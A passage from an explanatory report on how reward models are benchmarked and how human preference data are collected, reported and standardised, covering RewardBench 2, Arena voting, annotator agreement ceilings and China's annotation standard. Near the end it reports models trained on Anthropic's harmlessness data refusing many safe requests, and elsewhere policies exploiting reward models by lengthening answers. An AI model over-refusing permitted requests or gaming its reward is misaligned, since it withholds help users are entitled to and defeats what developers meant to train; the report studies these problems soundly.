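| Human preference | A vote between two chatbot replies | The reward model predicts what those voters like | The voters' slips and habits become the standard |
| An AI judge's preference | A language model's choice between two replies | The reward model agrees with that judge | The judge's biases become the standard |

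In the mathematics row, a score of 77% means the reward model preferred a wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time. In the human votes row, the same score may be close to the best possible result, because people disagree.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Ai2's first benchmark, bases its labels on correctness to avoid turning one group's subjective preferences into a target for everyone. This makes the labels easier to defend, but leaves out much of what developers hire annotators to judge.

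### The first RewardBench

*RewardBench* covers chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the rejected answers have a small but verifiable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. Judging by the count of mathematics and coding items in *RM-OPD* (2026), the benchmark has 740 safety items and 1,431 reasoning items. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) swap the two figures.

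Scores on RewardBench soon rose above 90%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% did not reliably do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80%. Sixteen of the top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so the top 20 represented fewer than 20 independent successes.

Some training data also overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of an earlier Skywork model removed 4,957 overlapping training pairs. A reward model trained on a test prompt may do well on it without being any better at judging new ones.

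### How Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that people asked a chatbot and agreed to share through the WildChat project. The safety prompts come from the existing CoCoNot dataset, and the researchers wrote the prompts for the Ties domain with help from AI. To build the full set, the researchers started with about 3,000 prompts, filtered them by hand, and made sure that none appeared in 20 common tests of language models. Otherwise, a reward model's score might seem to predict success on those tests just because the benchmark and the tests shared questions.

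| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two AI judges had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule, and people checked that obeying it had not spoiled the response |
| Mathematics | 183 | It has the right answer | The most common answer among several models' attempts served as the key, and people checked every item |
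| Safety | 450 | It handles a harmful request as a rubric requires, often by refusing | GPT-4o applied the rubric, and people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | People checked the method but not each item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers | People checked the items |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. In one mathematics item, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response calls it acute, and the incorrect ones call it obtuse, some after stating that 80° is more than 90°. To produce the incorrect responses for the Focus domain, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, so these responses are fluent answers to a different question.

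Several design decisions keep qualities other than the one being tested from affecting the result. In the instruction-following domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a reward model might have to choose between a poor response that obeys the rule and an excellent one that breaks it, with no clear right answer. Responses across the whole benchmark come from 20 models, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. The team also dropped types of safety request that developers disagree about how to handle, such as subjective questions.

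The factuality labels depend most on AI. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each set of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. Discarding these items removes many doubtful labels, but not errors that both models make. It also removes items that a careful person might have labeled correctly when one of the models was wrong.

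### Scoring four responses, and ties

When each item has four responses instead of two, random guessing gets 25% of items right instead of 50%. The test is also harder because the correct response has to score higher than all three others. A reward model that won each of these comparisons 90% of the time, independently, would get only 73% of items right. Reward models that led the first RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, though its different prompts also contribute to the drop.

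The Ties domain has items such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. Its score has two parts. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Here are two invented reward models:

| Reward model | "Red" | "Green" | "Brown" | Right answers above wrong ones? | Gap larger than spread? |
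|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes: 1.6 against 0.4 |
| Opinionated | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes | No: 0.5 against 3.0 |

A policy trained with the opinionated model would learn to output "red" every time. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this fault, which resembles the loss of acceptable answers in the Malaysian study of forced choices.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. The small domains also make the average less precise. For a leading model, the margin of error from sampling prompts is about 2 points, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

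### What RM-Bench and PPE add

RM-Bench, from 2024, tests whether a reward model gives more weight to content than to style. It reuses prompts from RewardBench. The rejected response contains a deliberate error, and each response appears in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct response has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, the styles match in "normal" ones, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in "hard" ones. The figures below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces most of them.

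| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The model in the first row scored below chance on the hard comparisons but 94.3% on the first RewardBench, which shows that the first RewardBench barely tested for the influence of style. A wide gap between a model's "easy" and "hard" scores suggests that the annotators who supplied its preference data, or the AI judges that replaced them, were rewarding length and formatting.

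Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also from 2024, measures human preference and correctness separately. Its preference set has about 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. Its correctness set takes questions from five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, and pairs right answers with wrong ones. A developer can therefore see whether a reward model can pick out correct answers, the answers voters prefer, or both. Malik and colleagues warn that the correctness questions are also commonly used to test finished models, so a high score may partly reflect earlier exposure to them.

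### Leading scores in 2026

By September 2026, developers usually reported a new reward model's results on several benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports results on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and two others. The table gives some of the highest published results. JudgeBench, in the last column, consists of difficult questions for which one answer is objectively wrong.

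| System | Kind | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, main 8B model | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, experimental 8B model | Trained reward model | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| *Skill-RM* (2026) | General model following an evaluation procedure | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| *Open Rubric System* (2026) | General model writing criteria for each pair | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 |

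The last two systems give an existing language model written instructions for comparing answers, rather than training a judge on preference data. Qwen3.5-27B, the model behind *Skill-RM*, scores 81.1 on RewardBench 2 without the *Skill-RM* procedure. GPT-4o scored 64.9 a year earlier. General models have therefore nearly caught up with reward models trained on millions of comparisons, though they cost more to run for each judgment.

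The score of 90.7 isn't strictly comparable with the other scores on RewardBench 2. *Open Rubric System* compares responses two at a time in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts conflict, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each response alone. A version of the system that also scored responses one by one reached 86.1.

Other papers change the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 items from each of the other domains to develop its method. *RM-OPD* uses only mathematics and safety. *R-Align* (2026) reports a score of 87.9 for Qwen3-14B, an older and smaller model than the one in *Skill-RM*, and describes its benchmarks as pairwise. If it split each item into separate pairs, guessing would score 50%, which would explain the high figure.

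Averages also hide large differences between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scored 81.9 on precise instructions, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork model, but it scored 72.4 on safety, compared with 96.7 for the Skywork model. A developer choosing between them should look at the domain that matters for the product.

### Picking the best output and training a policy

A benchmark is useful to a developer if it predicts downstream performance, since testing every reward model in a full training run would be expensive. Malik and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predict performance in both main uses of a reward model.

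In an experiment on best-of-N sampling, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their selections was 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many right that the selection hardly mattered. Most of the tests had checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that people would have liked the selected answers.

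They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
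| Same base as the policy, but trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on a different base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores were almost useless for predicting how well the trained policies performed. The scores differed by nearly 19 points and the policies by only 1.2, with a correlation of about −0.26. The best policy came from the reward model that ranked eighth of nine on the benchmark. The benchmark did identify the reward models with reversed labels, but a developer could usually detect those without it.

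The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers from a fixed set, but barely improved the policy. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama model. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they changed the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's data and training method to their own base model.

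Three reward models on one other base are too few to tell how general the problem is. Malik and colleagues also report only the best checkpoint from several training runs, so readers can't tell how often training went wrong. All nine matched reward models brought the policy to about the level that DPO reached with the same preference data (60.3), so these tests may have left little room for a better reward model to raise the score.

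### Why accuracy can mislead

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model much as a benchmark does, to rank ordinary outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's outputs, so a fixed test becomes less representative of them. Developers collect on-policy data for the same reason.

The scale of a reward model's scores also affects training. Dividing every score by ten leaves benchmark accuracy unchanged, but in the usual training objective it has the same effect as making β ten times larger. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the policy will change less. Malik and colleagues cite research by Razin and colleagues showing that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy.

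Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes do no harm in training and may even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

Two training experiments support the caution. *R-Align* found that two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar benchmark scores, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B as judge, its general performance collapsed with RRM-32B. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding about matched models, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, but a single pair of judges can't confirm it.

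*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on the Arena-Hard test. The reward model's size was a better predictor. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy learned to write longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### Personalized RewardBench and its six reward models

The benchmarks so far assume that one answer is better for everybody. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge what suits a particular user. Its 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society come from a dataset that also records what each user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that met those wishes and a rejected one that avoided them.

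Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the users' own criteria, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two differ only in personal fit, but the chosen responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on general qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. This may partly explain why reward models often picked the right response 65–75% of the time without any information about the user.

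The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses. It scored 98–99% when given the user's criteria. Giving reward models the user's past questions, however, lowered their accuracy. The main ranking therefore shows how well a reward model predicts what an unknown user wants, which isn't quite the same as adapting to a known user.

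Ma and colleagues tested the link with downstream performance by using six reward models to select the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy with PPO. An AI judge marked the results against each user's criteria. The benchmark column below averages the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank on benchmark | Rank for best of 16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
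| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues emphasise that both are higher than for two earlier personalised test sets. But the evidence is much too thin to call their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, as they do, because with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Leaving out the model with the lowest benchmark score, which came second in both downstream tests, would raise the correlations to 0.7 and 0.9.

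Ma and colleagues answer the concern about sample size by noting that each accuracy figure is based on about 1,000 pairs per subject area. This makes each model's accuracy estimate fairly precise but doesn't add any models to the comparison. Nothing limited over-optimization in the PPO runs either, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained one. The policies' ranks may reflect how easily a policy can exploit each reward model more than how well that reward model captures users' preferences.

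### Public votes as shared labels

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the largest public source of human labels for comparing chatbots. Visitors type any request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes cover real requests and recent models, whereas a fixed dataset soon goes out of date. But the site doesn't screen or train its voters, or tell them what "better" should mean. PPE takes its preference labels from these votes, so the same limitations apply to it.

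Style is a known influence on the votes. In 2024 the site's operators estimated its effect by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

d = difference in the models' strength + a × difference in length + b × difference in formatting

Length had the largest effect, and several models changed rank once the formula controlled for style. The operators responded by publishing style-controlled rankings. The correction is useful, but if thorough answers are longer and voters value thoroughness, the formula will attribute some real quality to length.

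Unequal access is a more disputed problem. In 2025, researchers led by Shivalika Singh at Cohere reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. The operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that votes cast after a release soon reduce the advantage of picking the luckiest version.

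That reply addresses the ranking of chatbots better than the use of votes as training data. A developer that receives more votes can train its reward model on the preferences of the same group of users that supplies the test labels. The model's score on a benchmark such as PPE may then rise without any improvement for people who never visit the site.

### What a benchmark can reveal about a collection protocol

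A benchmark can compare two sets of preference data if everything else stays the same. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each of two public mixtures, Tulu and Skywork, using five base models of about 8 billion parameters. These are the results for three of them:

| Base model | Factuality: Tulu data | Factuality: Skywork data | Focus: Tulu data | Focus: Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
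| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 92.3 |

Tulu data gave better results on factuality with all five base models, while Skywork data was better for focus. Combining the two mixtures gave the best average every time. A project could run the same test on its own data, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* did for search engines and other tools. Scores for each domain would also show where the tools helped.

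However, RewardBench 2's labels also came from a collection protocol, and a dataset collected in a similar way may have an advantage. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu data and made the first selection of accurate responses for the benchmark's factuality domain. The lead on factuality may therefore partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o's judgments of accuracy, including its mistakes. Claude's check reduces this risk only where the two models disagree.

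The problem is worse when people legitimately differ. Suppose a project recruits older people to judge jokes about age, and they reject jokes that most Arena voters enjoy. A reward model trained on their answers would do worse on a test built from Arena votes, even though the project had measured what it set out to measure. If a benchmark has one correct label per item, a low score doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed with the Arena voters or were careless.

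RewardBench 2 avoids the problem by keeping mostly to questions with defensible answers. It can therefore show whether annotators caught a wrong deadline in the tenant's letter, but not whether they were the right people to decide how firmly the letter should threaten the landlord.

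## Why results are hard to compare, and what a common standard would have to fix

The highest score a reward model can reach on a test depends on how much the test's annotators agree with one another, and papers often don't report this agreement. If one paper reports that its reward model picks the output annotators preferred in 72% of test pairs, and another reports 80% on a different test, readers can't tell from the scores alone which model is better.

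### The highest score a test allows

In a hypothetical test, annotators split 90/10 on half of the pairs and 60/40 on the other half, and each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator. A reward model that always picks the output most annotators prefer would match, on average, 90% of the labels in the first half and 60% in the second, or 75% overall. No reward model can have a higher expected accuracy on this test.

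Taking the majority of three votes raises this ceiling. If a share p of annotators prefers the more popular output, a majority of three picks it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

That gives 97% for the 90/10 pairs and 65% for the 60/40 pairs, or 81% overall. If the designers also discard every pair on which the three annotators disagree, the ceiling rises to 94%, because this removes most of the close pairs. The second column below applies the same rules to a test with 95/5 and 85/15 splits.

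| Test labels | Ceiling with 90/10 and 60/40 splits | Ceiling with 95/5 and 85/15 splits |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per pair | 75% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 81% | 97% |
| Only pairs on which all three agree | 94% | Almost 100% |

With one annotator per pair, a score of 72% on the first test is 3 points below the ceiling, and a score of 80% on the second is 10 points below. If each model's errors are spread evenly over the pairs, the first model picks the majority's choice 94% of the time and the second 87.5%, so the model with the lower score is better. But if both models err only on the closer pairs, they do so 85% and 86% of the time, because picking the less popular output in a 60/40 pair lowers the score only slightly.

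The agreement rate alone does not determine the ceiling. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree on 67% of pairs in the first test. A test with that agreement rate could have a ceiling anywhere from 67%, if some pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly split, to 79%, if every pair had the same split.

Collecting several votes on each pair in a sample narrows the range of estimates for how often an annotator agrees with the true majority. The average share of votes for the winning output gives an upper limit, since chance produces a winner even when opinion is evenly divided. The rate at which each annotator matches the majority of the others gives a lower limit, since a few votes don't always identify the true majority.

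Lambert and colleagues put agreement between people and reward models in the early RLHF papers at roughly 60% to 75%. Readers can't tell from these figures which reward models were good without knowing the highest agreement achievable in each paper.

### What papers leave out

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how fully researchers report human evaluations of long generated texts, such as summaries and dialogue. They started with 9,172 papers from five major language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used keywords and a vote by three language models to narrow these to 1,891. Five people read a sample of 356 from 2024 and 2025 and found that 284 used human judges to evaluate long generated texts.

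One review looked for 20 details in each paper and gave credit for any information, however thin. Its reviewers expected most papers to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported seven. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

| Detail | Papers reporting it | What a reader can't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% | What the scores mean |
| Number of items | 85% | The margin of error |
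| Number of annotators | 77% | Whether a few people decided the result |
| Guidelines | 52% | Whether two studies asked the same thing |
| Agreement | 46% | How much people disagreed |
| Where annotators came from | 35% | Whose judgment the study measured |
| How disagreements became one answer | 31% | Which ceiling applies |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% | How far to trust that figure |
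| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Filtering of answers | 6% | Whether the designers removed dissenters |

Filtering matters because changing which annotators are counted can change the labels, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with ratings of harm. But the audit can't show how many papers filtered annotators without reporting it, because its coding form had a single answer for "no" and "not applicable". A paper that removed nobody was coded the same as one that removed people without saying so, and readers of those papers couldn't tell the two apart either.

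No paper used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many items a study needs. The median study had 170 items. With that many, a result of 75% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so two such studies would have to differ by about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Even careful authors get these details wrong. Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement between their own coders on yes-or-no questions, but give 73% in a paragraph they offer as a model for others. The 81% also comes from only five papers.

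Their first recommendation is that researchers report the basic facts, which they say takes only a few sentences. The sample paragraph supports this. They also recommend that researchers consider earlier designs and explain why they keep or change them. Only a quarter of the papers cited earlier work to justify the qualities they measured. Finally, they want higher standards for studies that use human answers as the reference for testing AI judges. They found no obvious improvement in the reporting of such studies.

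The audit covers academic evaluations but not the collection of training data, about which commercial developers disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* checked the public documents on six families of language models for answers to ten questions. Six of the ten answers were missing from the documents on Google's Gemma, including who the annotators were and how many comparisons they made. Across all six families, the paper found information about annotators' backgrounds only in the early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

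Fuller reporting is possible even for a large collection. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes preference data from 3,603 people in five countries. It gives the collection dates, the exact instructions, the hourly pay ($28 to $90, depending on country and education) and the number of conversations per person. It also makes clear that annotators were to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric, which a reader needs to know before comparing the data with InstructGPT's.

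### Forms that already exist

Researchers have designed several forms for documenting datasets and experiments. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets*, a set of questions that the makers of any dataset should answer. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, whose third version Anja Belz and Craig Thomson published in 2025, covers experiments in which people judge text. Researchers who submit papers to ACL conferences complete a checklist on responsible research. Lambert and colleagues recommend *Reward Reports*, which document a reinforcement learning system and its goals as they change.

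| Form | Most useful for preference data | Main gap for preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets | Purpose, collectors and their pay, cleaning, whether the raw data survive | No specific questions on answer format or ties |
| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Type and number of annotators, exact question and scale, quality checks, agreement | How answers become training labels |
| ACL checklist | Instructions, recruitment, pay, ethics review, annotators' characteristics | Agreement and discarded answers |
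| Reward Reports | What the system should optimise, and how that changes | Individual judgments |

A preference project could cover most of what a reader needs by combining the first two forms. It would also have to report the steps that turn an annotator's click into a "chosen" label, and which version of the policy wrote the outputs. Both affect the reward model but matter little in the ordinary evaluations and datasets the forms were designed for.

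Someone also has to check the form. The ACL checklist covers pay and ethics review, yet only 29% of the papers in the audit mentioned pay and 11% ethics review. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely verify the answers.

### China's annotation standard

China seems to be the only country with a national standard specifically for annotating the training data of generative AI. The standard, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that it is recommended and not compulsory in itself. The drafting group included government bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei.

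CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 draft into English as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2025). In December 2025, CSET (2025) had still not found a public copy of the final version. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued the standard with China's standards agency, and the full Chinese text is now available through the news service MLex as *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (SAMR, 2025).

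| Area | Main requirements in the final text |
|---|---|
| Staff | Training and a test before work starts; separate roles for annotating, reviewing, settling disputes and supervising; nobody reviews a task that they also annotate |
| Rules | Written goals, data format, method and quality measures; examples of good and bad answers; separate rules for ordinary and safety data |
| Checks | People from outside the current batch check random samples; the organiser keeps records of checks and corrections |
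| Safety content | Preferably at least 3% of all items, and at least 200 for each main risk; at least one reviewer approves every safety item |
| Failed batches | The organiser discards a batch if more than 5% of its safety items fail, or if its ordinary items contain illegal or harmful content |

The draft recommended that safety items make up at least 30% of fine-tuning data. The final text is much less demanding, recommending 3% of all data. But its recommended 200 items for each risk could still require a lot of work. An earlier technical document on which China based its related safety standard names more than 30 risks, so 200 separate items for each would come to over 6,000. CSET notes that "safety" here is broad enough to include censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

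One of the examples for annotators also changed. In both versions, a user planning a trip asks about Beijing, and the good answer is a long description of the city. The bad answer in the draft was just a short one, which might have taught annotators to prefer length. In the final text, the bad answer advises the user to visit Nanjing instead, and a note explains that this answer is not useful.

The standard may improve annotation management, but it won't make research results comparable. It defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking several responses to a prompt, but doesn't specify the scale, the handling of ties, the number of annotators or a measure of agreement. A company that has one person rate each response from 1 to 5 could comply, and so could a company that has five people rank four responses.

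Under the standard, when annotators disagree, a designated arbitrator decides the answer or rejects it. This suits a project in which annotators apply the designers' rules, but in a survey of opinion it would replace the result with one person's ruling. The organiser has to keep a record of the arbitration but doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders couldn't use the votes to calculate a ceiling. CSET also doubts that all firms rushing to develop new models will follow the standard.

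### What common protocols would offer

If two projects used the same questions, instructions and checks, a difference in their results would more likely come from the annotators or the outputs they judged. At present, the cause could be anything from the option to mark a tie to the rule for combining votes.

Lambert and colleagues called for common tests of reward models in 2023, when developers mostly tested each model on data held out from its own training set. Such a test can show whether the model learned from the collected feedback, but not whether that feedback was any good. Shared benchmarks now let developers compare reward models on the same items, although the scores poorly predict the quality of a policy trained with the model.

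A tested protocol would also save newcomers from repeating known mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators rewarded copied summaries in 2019, and Anthropic's red-teamers chose the worse reply in 2022. The developers recognised both problems after collecting the data, and small teams often can't afford to collect it again.

### What a standard could get wrong

A single standard question would not suit every project. Coyne's three purposes require different people and wording, so a protocol for applying company policy would be the wrong way to find out what older people consider offensive.

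A standard can also spread a poor method. Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness is the best example. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations in which annotators had judged one reply less harmful than the other. They sorted the preferred replies into three groups:

| Preferred reply | Share | Typical case |
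|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The model refuses or explains why the request is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | The model misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | The model gives a harmful answer, but the alternative was worse |

Only one researcher judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. The method explains the overall pattern, since annotators often had to choose between two bad replies.

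The researchers then trained three small, older models on the data. GPT-2 refused 0.1% of safe requests when trained only on the helpfulness data and 34% when trained on the full dataset. The refusal rate reached 92% for safe requests that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% for those that mentioned older people. The program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it probably counted some confused replies as refusals. But the models could also have learned to give confused replies from the data.

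By 2024 more than 1,000 papers had cited Anthropic's study, and developers had used its dataset to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues read 100 prominent papers that cite it. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the data to test training methods or cited the study as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic had described the trade-off as a limitation of its data, but later papers often treated it as an unavoidable consequence of safety.

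This case also supports openness, because outsiders could find the faults only after Anthropic published the data. They can't run the same audit on newer, private collections.

Developers can also overfit a fixed test without training on its items, by picking whichever model scores best on it. Suppose a developer builds 20 reward models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, and scores them on the same 1,000 pairs. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 77.5% by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. Scoring the chosen model on a second, hidden set of items would reveal the gain.

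Finally, companies guard their data and methods. Lambert points out that this prevents the important check of whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions given to its annotators. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes the behaviour it wants, but outsiders don't know how it turns that description into instructions for annotators.

These objections are much stronger against a single compulsory question or a permanent test set than against standard reporting. A company can state how many annotators judged each pair without publishing the pairs, and two projects with different purposes can describe their methods in the same format. Mei and colleagues accept that documentation takes time when models change quickly, but a project already needs most of the details to pay its annotators and train its model.

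### Anchor items

Reporting reveals differences but doesn't explain them. Exam boards have a similar problem when two groups of students sit different papers, and one solution is to put some of the same questions in both. Preference projects could do this with *anchor items*, a shared set of pairs that every project labels alongside its own. Unlike gold items, anchor items don't need a correct answer.

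Suppose annotators agree on 67% of pairs in project A and 82% in project B. Both then label the same anchor items.

| Result on the anchor items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 74% agreement in both projects | Project B's own pairs were easier |
| 67% in A and 82% in B | B's people, instructions or checks produce more agreement |
| Similar agreement, but the majorities often prefer different outputs | The projects are measuring different things |

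In the last case, both projects could be right if one asked lawyers which letter was correct and the other asked tenants which letter they would send.

To separate the effect of the annotators from that of the instructions, each project could ask a random half of its annotators a question shared by all projects about the anchor items, such as "Which reply do you prefer?". The other half would follow the project's usual instructions. If the projects' results differ only under their own instructions, the instructions are the likely cause.

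With 200 anchor pairs and two annotators per pair, each project's agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect the 15-point gap in the example, but not a 5-point gap. Each project would need to collect only 400 answers.

Anchor items would need to be regularly updated, because replies from old models become too easy to judge and public items may end up in the training data of chatbots that some annotators secretly consult. The organisers could replace a quarter of the set each year and keep the rest, so that results can still be compared from one year to the next. The set would also need items in several languages and subjects, since annotators' judgments of legal letters are a poor guide to how they judge jokes.

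### Changing one choice at a time

Anchor items can show that two protocols produce different answers, but not which of the dozens of choices in each protocol caused the difference. Finding that out takes experiments that change one choice at a time.

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three researchers relabelled 160 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with added options for "both are good" and "both are bad". Comparing the new labels with the old ones is useful for finding doubtful labels, but it can't isolate the effect of the added options because the annotators changed too. The original annotators were crowd workers, while the new ones were members of a laboratory who knew the dataset. A controlled version would randomly assign half of one group of annotators to the original options and half to the expanded set.

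Such experiments need more answers than most studies collect. An experiment would need about 7,100 independent answers from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 75% to 77%. At a dollar each, the answers would cost about $14,000, or 3% of the $500,000 data contract that Lambert describes as typical. At ten dollars each, they would cost more than a quarter of the contract. A small team would have to look for larger effects or share the work with others.

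The most useful experiments would compare options where major projects differ without good evidence, such as how to screen annotators and whether to allow ties. Researchers should train a reward model and a policy on the data from each option, because a change that raises agreement may not improve either. Companies that have run such comparisons could publish the results without releasing any preference data.

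### A completed reporting record

The record below is for an invented study of an assistant that advises tenants. It covers the details that affect the label, the ceiling or how the result should be interpreted.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn which replies experienced housing advisers would send; their answers are evidence and can overrule the designers |
| Annotators | 24 advisers from four charities; 31 took a paid trial and 7 failed; £22 an hour |
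| Dates | 2–27 March 2026 |
| Instructions | Full text published; from 9 March, annotators also had to check every legal deadline |
| Prompts | 5,000 questions from a charity's website, without personal details |
| Outputs | Two replies to each question from the 1 March version of the policy |
| Question | "Which reply would you send?", with two strengths of preference; separate buttons for "equally good", "can't tell" and "neither is acceptable" |
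| Screen and tools | Random positions; search engines allowed, chatbots banned |
| Answers per pair | One for 4,700 pairs; five for 300 randomly chosen pairs, used only for testing |
| Extra answers | 240 repeats, ten per person; 200 anchor pairs with two annotators each |
| Checks | The same answer on 83% of repeats; nobody removed |
| Training labels | 3,900 pairs, after dropping 450 marked "equally good", 210 "neither" and 140 "can't tell"; strength of preference not used |
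| Agreement | 72% on the test pairs and 70% on the anchor pairs, counting only answers that chose a reply |
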